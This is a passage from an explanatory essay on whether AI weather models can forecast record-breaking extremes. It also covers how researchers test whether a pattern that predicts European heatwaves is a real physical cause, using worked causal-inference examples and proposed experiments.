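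These scores also count days without a record. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat two days ahead came from such days, on which it gave lower probabilities to records that didn't happen. Its score barely changed on days when records were broken. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference data, the other three AI models generally lost their advantage for heat just beyond the record, though most regained it for larger margins. Evidence at those margins is limited, since only 28 cases exceeded the heat record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly maxima for that month.

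Forecasts of tropical cyclones have also improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on 178 cyclones. The two models in operational use beat ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5, even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture the core of an intense cyclone, so a model can reproduce ERA5 accurately and still make the strongest storms too weak.

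The 2026 results, especially those for temperature, therefore count against a general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond the record. They provide less evidence about mechanisms. *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), a benchmark published in November, addresses the physical structure of extreme events more directly. The newer design has not helped with the butterfly effect so far, since GenCast was among the models that failed Selz and Craig's test.

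### How an error at the extremes distorts an explanation

A network may represent ordinary blocking well but misrepresent what makes the most extreme cases so severe. For example, suppose the made-up formula 2a + ab now gives the real temperature anomaly, where a is the strength of the high and b is the dryness of the soil. A network reproduces the anomaly exactly up to 8 °C, but above that its forecasts rise only half as fast as the real anomaly. Researchers then set the soil to normal (b = 0) in the network and compare its forecasts with and without the change.

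| Day | Real anomaly | Network's forecast | Real effect of dry soil | Effect in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heat (a = 2, b = 1) | 6 °C | 6 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| Extreme heat (a = 3, b = 2) | 12 °C | 10 °C | 6 °C | 4 °C |

The experiment gives the right answer on the ordinary day but understates the effect of dry soil by a third on the extreme day. Removing the high instead would cool the extreme day's forecast by 10 °C when the real effect is 12 °C, an error of only a sixth. So the network underestimates both the heat and the importance of the soil relative to the high. Tests on ordinary summers would not reveal the problem.

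Physics-based models also have errors. They solve equations for the large-scale flow but approximate clouds, soil and turbulence, and climate models tend to end blocks too soon. An experiment with such a model could therefore underestimate how much a block dries the soil. AI weather models learn from a reanalysis in which observations keep the blocks close to their real duration, so they might represent this part of the mechanism better. Researchers could test this by starting both kinds of model from the first days of many observed blocks and comparing how long the blocks last and how much the ground beneath them warms.

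## When does a predictive pattern become an established mechanism?

A precursor can improve a network's forecasts of weather outside its training data without helping to cause the event, because a pattern only has to be correlated with an event to help predict it.

### A useful predictor with no effect

Let U be the strength of a wave train, X the pressure at a place upstream of France and Y the temperature in France a week later. In a made-up atmosphere, the wave train drives both of the others:

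X = U + noise

Y = U + noise

U has a variance of 1. The two noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 0.25. X and Y therefore have variances of 1.25 and a covariance of 1. The best linear forecast of Y multiplies X by

covariance / variance of X = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

The correlation between X and Y is also 0.8, so the forecast explains 64% of the variance in temperature.

If a network learns this forecast, a perfect attribution map with X = 0 as the reference assigns all of it to X. The map describes the network correctly, since X is its only input. But X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so raising the upstream pressure by one unit without changing the wave train would not change the temperature in France.

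Kretschmer, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Causal Pathways of Teleconnections*, explain how causal inference theory separates the two quantities. In its notation, do(X = 1) means that someone sets X to 1, while X = 1 means only that X happens to have that value. Here the averages are

E( Y | X = 1 ) = 0.8

E( Y | do(X = 1) ) = 0

A network trained on past weather learns what usually accompanies X. A claim about a mechanism concerns what would follow from changing X.

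Now suppose that X lies on the path from the wave train to the heat. The wave train changes the upstream pressure as before, but the pressure then changes the temperature:

Y = 0.8X + noise

If this noise has a variance of 0.45, the slope, the correlation and the attribution map all stay the same, but raising X by one unit now raises Y by 0.8. If all the noise follows a bell curve, no amount of data on X and Y alone can distinguish the two cases.

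Measuring the wave train helps, but not always. The table shows what happens when a regression includes both X and U.

| What drives what | Slope of Y on X alone | Slope with U held fixed | Change in Y if someone raises X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U drives X and Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| U drives X, X drives Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X drives U, U drives Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the upstream pressure (X) sets off the wave train (U), which causes the heat. Holding U fixed blocks the whole influence of X, so X looks useless although it is a cause. The data are identical to those in the top row, so only outside knowledge, such as whether X or U comes first, can distinguish the two cases.

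### Maps that can confirm but hardly surprise

Researchers often judge an attribution map by whether it agrees with known physics. Such agreement is weak evidence if a network that had learned no mechanism would produce a similar map. Suppose that 90% of networks that have learned the real mechanism highlight a high-pressure system and dry soil, but so do 80% of networks that have only learned what usually accompanies heat. A researcher who thought the two kinds of network equally likely should, after seeing this map, raise the probability that the network has learned the real mechanism from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

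Researchers rarely treat an unfamiliar map as evidence against the physics either, because they can blame the network or the attribution method. In *Tackling the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-off in a Hierarchy of Machine Learning Models*, Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues say that the high over the Norwegian Sea in some of their optimal inputs reinforces earlier studies linking high pressure there to heat in western Europe, although those inputs were not very robust. If an equally unreliable high had appeared over Kazakhstan, for example, it would probably have attracted less interest.

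Mengaldo (2025), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, is more hopeful that explanations of AI systems can lead to discoveries. According to a referee's *Review of "Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science"*, the paper lists two possible results of comparing an explanation with existing knowledge, either nothing new or new knowledge. The referee adds false knowledge as a third, and asks how scientists should recognise it when a finding doesn't connect with anything they already know. The referee thinks explanations provide only hypotheses, which scientists must then verify in the usual way. In a heatwave study, scientists could guard against false knowledge by writing down in advance which maps would count against the proposed mechanism.

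### Averages over different causes and different stages

Suppose half of the heatwaves in a dataset follow a deep trough off Portugal when the soil is moist, and the other half follow dry soil without a trough. The average attribution map would show a moderate trough and moderately dry soil. A reader could infer that the two work together, although no heatwave in the data had both.

The French heatwave study contains a milder case. The linear model's weights form a broad, coherent pattern across the Atlantic, but Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues note that no single day they examined shows the whole pattern. They also tried to sort the convolutional network's optimal inputs into types. Many individual grid points had two preferred values, but the maps as a whole didn't fall into distinct groups. Sorting the heatwaves themselves by circulation before averaging would be a more direct check, but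 would leave fewer events in each group.

Averages can also mix the start of a heatwave with its continuation, and most of the examples in the French study come from the continuation. Once a hot spell is under way, dry soil and a raised 500 hPa level help to predict further heat, but they are partly results of the earlier heat. An average over the whole spell is therefore little help in identifying what started it.

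A study of onset could keep only the days that follow normal temperatures and leave a gap before the forecast period. Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues suggest training a separate model for each stage, but note that this requires defining the stages precisely and leaves less data for each.

### Equal skill from different patterns

Two networks can forecast equally well from different information. Suppose that heat depends on two patterns, A and B:

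Y = A + B + noise

All three terms are independent and have a variance of 1. A network that relies only on A and one that relies only on B each explain a third of the variance in Y, but their attribution maps have nothing in common. A network that used both patterns would explain two-thirds.

Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues overlook this possibility when they infer, from the equal skill of their scattering and convolutional networks, that the scattering network misses nothing significant in the other's predictions. A simple check would be to average the two networks' forecasts. Averaging also cancels some random training errors, so this average should be compared with the average of two retrained copies of one network. If the mixed pair did clearly better, each network would probably have some information that the other lacked.

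### Would networks with understandable parts solve the problem?

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, want climate scientists to rely less on explaining finished networks and more on building them from parts whose roles they know. They distinguish three types of understanding:

- Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs.
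- Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs are related to its inputs. Attribution methods can provide this.
- Component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or an error.

They base this on how climate scientists correct physics-based models. In the 1990s, several of these models implied that the ocean carried heat northward in the Southern Hemisphere, when it should flow south towards the pole. Gleckler and colleagues suspected that the simulated clouds caused the error. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the implied heat flow turned southward.

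O'Loughlin and colleagues also describe three networks that Beucler and colleagues trained to imitate convection in a simulated climate. One had layers that enforced conservation laws, such as those for energy and water. Another was penalized in training for breaking these laws, and the third had no constraint. The unconstrained network performed best in the training climate, but the other two did better in a climate 4 °C warmer. O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained network may have done well in the training climate for the wrong reasons.

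Testing in a warmer climate is a useful way to separate networks with similar skill, because a relationship based on physics should survive a change of climate better than an accidental one. But the penalised network also did well in the warmer climate, so the result supports including physical laws more than it supports making the network's parts understandable. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that a network can perform well without having the laws built into its structure, but they prefer to build them in because this makes it easier to identify why a network succeeds.

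The philosopher Julie Jebeile and the machine-learning researcher Imme Ebert-Uphoff refereed O'Loughlin and colleagues' paper and published their objections. Jebeile pointed to earlier work arguing that the parts of a climate model interact so closely that scientists often can't trace an error to a single part. Ebert-Uphoff agreed with the goal but said it was already well known, notably from Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article. She added that modern AI tools don't naturally divide into modules, so imposing modules on them takes considerable effort and may not always be possible.

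In *Reviewer comments and our responses* (2024), O'Loughlin and colleagues answer that tracing errors is difficult but not impossible, and that understanding comes in degrees. To show that many climate scientists still need the advice, they classified 178 AI publications from three journals and found that 132 applied black boxes. One practical reason to keep attribution methods, according to Higgs and colleagues, is that researchers can quickly apply them to newly published models. This speed matters because the leading weather models change every year.

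*Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (O'Loughlin, 2026) argues that component-level understanding lets scientists answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. However, these questions are about changes to the model. The 2024 reply likewise describes its aim as understanding "models rather than … real-world phenomena". In the common-cause example, the network only computes 0.8 × X, so anyone can understand it completely, but X still has no effect on the heat.

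### Benchmarks, retraining and denial

Establishing that a precursor reflects a physical mechanism takes a series of tests. It makes sense to start with those that need the fewest resources, because a pattern that fails one of them may not be worth a more demanding experiment.

The first step is to compare the deep network with a linear benchmark. In the French study, this comparison showed that the high-pressure system and the dry soil could be found without a deep network, so the finer oscillations were the only possible discovery. The benchmark measures what the deep network adds to the forecast but does not test for cause. Dry soil does heat the air, for example, even though a linear model can find that pattern.

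Retraining then shows whether the pattern depends on one network's random starting weights or choice of data. Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues trained each model five times. In one convolutional network, the optimal inputs were most consistent in their soil moisture over the northeastern corner of France. A researcher with only that network might have proposed that the region plays a special role, but the other four networks did not consistently show the same pattern.

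The next step is denial, or withholding the pattern, which can take two forms in a task-specific network. Masking the pattern in the input of a trained network shows how much that network depends on it. Training a new network without the pattern shows whether the other inputs can replace it. Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues also suggest the reverse experiment, giving a network only the pattern.

Even a large loss of skill doesn't establish a cause. Withholding X in the common-cause example removes all the skill, although X has no effect on the heat. Erasing a region's weather in a global AI model, as in the South China experiments, is a stronger test because the model then simulates how the atmosphere would develop without that weather.

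### Starting from the pattern instead of the event

Studies of extremes usually collect the events and look at what preceded them. But how well a pattern predicts an event also depends on how often the pattern occurs overall. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 summer days lead to a heatwave, and a certain pattern is present on 300 of those 500, or 60%. If the pattern is present on half of all summer days, 6% of the days with the pattern lead to a heatwave, hardly more than the overall rate of 5%. If it is present on only 1,000 days, the chance is 30%.

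Looking only at events can also create false connections between their causes. Suppose a strong high and dry soil each occur on 20% of days, independently of each other, and either can bring heat but nothing else can. On hot days, the soil is then dry 20% of the time when there is a high and always dry when there isn't. Someone studying only hot days would wrongly conclude that highs tend to occur over moist soil.

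Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting all the days on which a pattern occurs and examining what follows. Davenport and Diffenbaugh partly did this in their study of the US Midwest, by testing whether a given circulation pattern now brought more rain. For a new precursor, a good comparison would match each day that has the pattern with a day that lacks it but has similar soil moisture and broad circulation. This removes the influence of the matched conditions, but not of conditions the researchers did not match.

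### Causal graphs

Researchers use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to decide which variables to hold fixed. Kretschmer and colleagues apply these graphs to teleconnections, or influences between distant regions, using observation-based data for 1949–2019.

One of their examples is summer rain in Denmark and the Mediterranean, which has a correlation of −0.24. They assume that neither affects the other and that the North Atlantic Oscillation drives both:

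Denmark ← North Atlantic Oscillation → Mediterranean

A rise of one standard deviation in the oscillation's index lowers rainfall by 0.58 standard deviations in Denmark and raises it by 0.42 in the Mediterranean. If the graph is right, the correlation between rainfall in the two regions should be about −0.58 × 0.42 = −0.24, as observed. When the researchers removed the oscillation's influence from both rainfall records, the correlation fell to 0.01. This fits the graph well, although 71 summers are too few to rule out a weak direct link between the regions.

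Another example is winter rain in California, which El Niño affects by shifting the jet stream over the Pacific:

El Niño → jet stream → California

A regression on El Niño alone gives it a coefficient of 0.34. Adding the jet to the regression lowers the coefficient to 0.05, because holding the jet fixed blocks the path through which El Niño acts. The small coefficient therefore doesn't mean that El Niño is unimportant.

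Kretschmer and colleagues stress that the two examples are statistically indistinguishable. In both, controlling for a third variable almost removes a correlation, and only physical knowledge shows which variable causes which. An attribution map for a network that received both El Niño and the jet as inputs would have the same problem. It could show El Niño contributing almost nothing, which would be correct about the network but misleading about the climate.

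To estimate the effect of the trough west of Iberia on the June 2026 heat, researchers would need to hold the earlier wave train fixed, since it may have produced both the trough and the high over Europe. They should not hold the flow of air from North Africa fixed, because the trough could have contributed to the heat through that flow.

A variable can both affect a suspected cause and carry that cause's influence. Kretschmer and colleagues consider the disputed idea that a loss of autumn sea ice north of Russia weakens the winter polar vortex, a ring of strong winds high above the Arctic. Pressure over the Ural Mountains affects the ice but may also carry the ice's influence to the vortex. They hold the pressure fixed only in autumn, because they assume it carries the influence later, and estimate an effect of 0.21 standard deviations. If some of the influence passes through the Urals during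 autumn, holding the autumn pressure fixed removes part of the effect they want to measure.

Holding a common cause fixed also works only as well as researchers can measure that cause. Suppose that, in the made-up atmosphere where the wave train drives both X and Y, their index of the wave train is as noisy as X. A regression on X and the index gives each a weight of 0.44, so X still appears to affect the heat.

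Kretschmer and colleagues start from a causal graph that experts have drawn. Causal discovery methods, which Jakob Runge and others have applied to climate data, are designed to infer the graph's arrows from the data instead. The methods test whether the link between two variables remains after accounting for other variables, often measured at earlier times. This can suggest connections that nobody had considered, but an unmeasured common cause can still produce a false link.

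### Forcing the pattern in a physics-based model

A forced experiment changes the suspected cause directly. Researchers run a physics-based model with and without the pattern, keep everything else the same, and compare the events that follow. They need many runs of each version to average out chaotic differences. The mechanism-denial study of whether eddies sustain blocks used this method.

Showing that the pattern changes the heat establishes that it is a cause in the model, but a mechanism also includes the steps in between. Researchers can test a step by blocking it. For example, they could force a spring high over France in two sets of runs, keeping the soil at its normal moisture in only one. If the high leads to a hotter June only when the soil can dry out, soil drying is a necessary step.

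The model may respond differently from the atmosphere, so Kretschmer and colleagues suggest comparing its response with the effect estimated from observations using a causal graph. The two estimates can have different errors, so agreement between them is more convincing than either estimate alone.

Occasionally a natural experiment can test whether a link is causal. The ozone hole delayed the yearly breakdown of the southern polar vortex in the late twentieth century. Saggioro and Shepherd had estimated from natural variations how the timing of the breakdown affects the jet stream. According to Kretschmer and colleagues, this estimate was a good predictor of the jet's observed shift towards the pole. The ozone hole is unrelated to El Niño, which affects both the vortex and the jet, so the result supports a causal link between the two.

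### Do the Atlantic oscillations help cause heat in France?

The scattering network found oscillations with a wavelength of about 400 km over the North Atlantic, which are the most specific new driver of heatwaves proposed in the studies of France. They have passed some of these tests, but none of the tests for causation.

| Test | Progress | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
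| Linear benchmark | Done | A linear model matches the scattering network's skill |
| Retraining | Five networks, all on one simulation | The pattern is absent from observations or from other climate models |
| Denial | Only for all fine oscillations at once | Removing the 400 km Atlantic oscillations alone costs no skill |
| Starting from the pattern | Not done | Days with the oscillations bring no more heat than similar days without them |
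| Causal graph | Not done | The link disappears when the earlier state of the jet is held fixed |
| Forced experiment | Not done | Adding or removing the oscillations in a climate model doesn't change the heat |

The five retrained networks were not fully independent, because each learned from 640 of the same 800 years and any two shared 480 of them. The importance of the 400 km oscillations varied by only about one percentage point around 20% across the networks, but they could all have learned the same peculiarity of one climate model.

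The claim is about 400 km oscillations over the Atlantic, but in the denial experiment Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues also removed all the other filters, 24 in total, across the whole hemisphere. The drop in skill therefore reflects the loss of the 100, 200 and 400 km oscillations together, including those over France and Iceland. A quick test would be to remove only the 400 km filters over the Atlantic and retrain the network. If the skill stayed the same, the researchers would have no evidence that these oscillations improve the forecast.

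If the oscillations passed, the jet stream would be the most obvious common cause to examine. A sharp, strong jet could both produce the height pattern that the filters detect and steer warm weather towards France. Researchers should measure the jet a few days before the oscillations, because holding the later jet fixed might block the path through which the oscillations act, as with El Niño and California.

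Lovo, Lancelin and colleagues propose finding out which conditions favour the oscillations, then forcing them in a climate model. The experiment would have to change the oscillations while keeping the broad pattern of highs and lows the same, and adjust the wind and temperature to match the new heights. If the filters are really detecting the edge of the jet, it may be impossible to change the oscillations without also changing the jet. The experiment would then test whether a sharper jet brings heat, which is a different mechanism.

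The published scores give a rough idea of how many runs it would take. The two-week temperature has a standard deviation of about 1.9 °C, judging by the threshold for the hottest 5%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the rise in skill from 0.286 to 0.310 means that the fine oscillations explain about 3% more of the variance, which corresponds to a typical contribution of about 0.3 °C. The part of the temperature that the network can't predict has a standard deviation of about 1.3 °C. With 250 runs with the oscillations and 250 without, the uncertainty in the average difference would be about

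1.3 × √(2 / 250) ≈ 0.12 °C

An effect of 0.3 °C should therefore be detectable. The 500 two-week runs amount to about 19 years of simulated weather, a small fraction of the 1,000 years the study already used.

If the runs showed no difference within this uncertainty, the oscillations would not have an effect as large as expected in that model, though they could still be useful precursors. Clear warming would show that they cause heat in the model. Researchers would then need to find out how they do so and check whether the same steps occur in observed summers.
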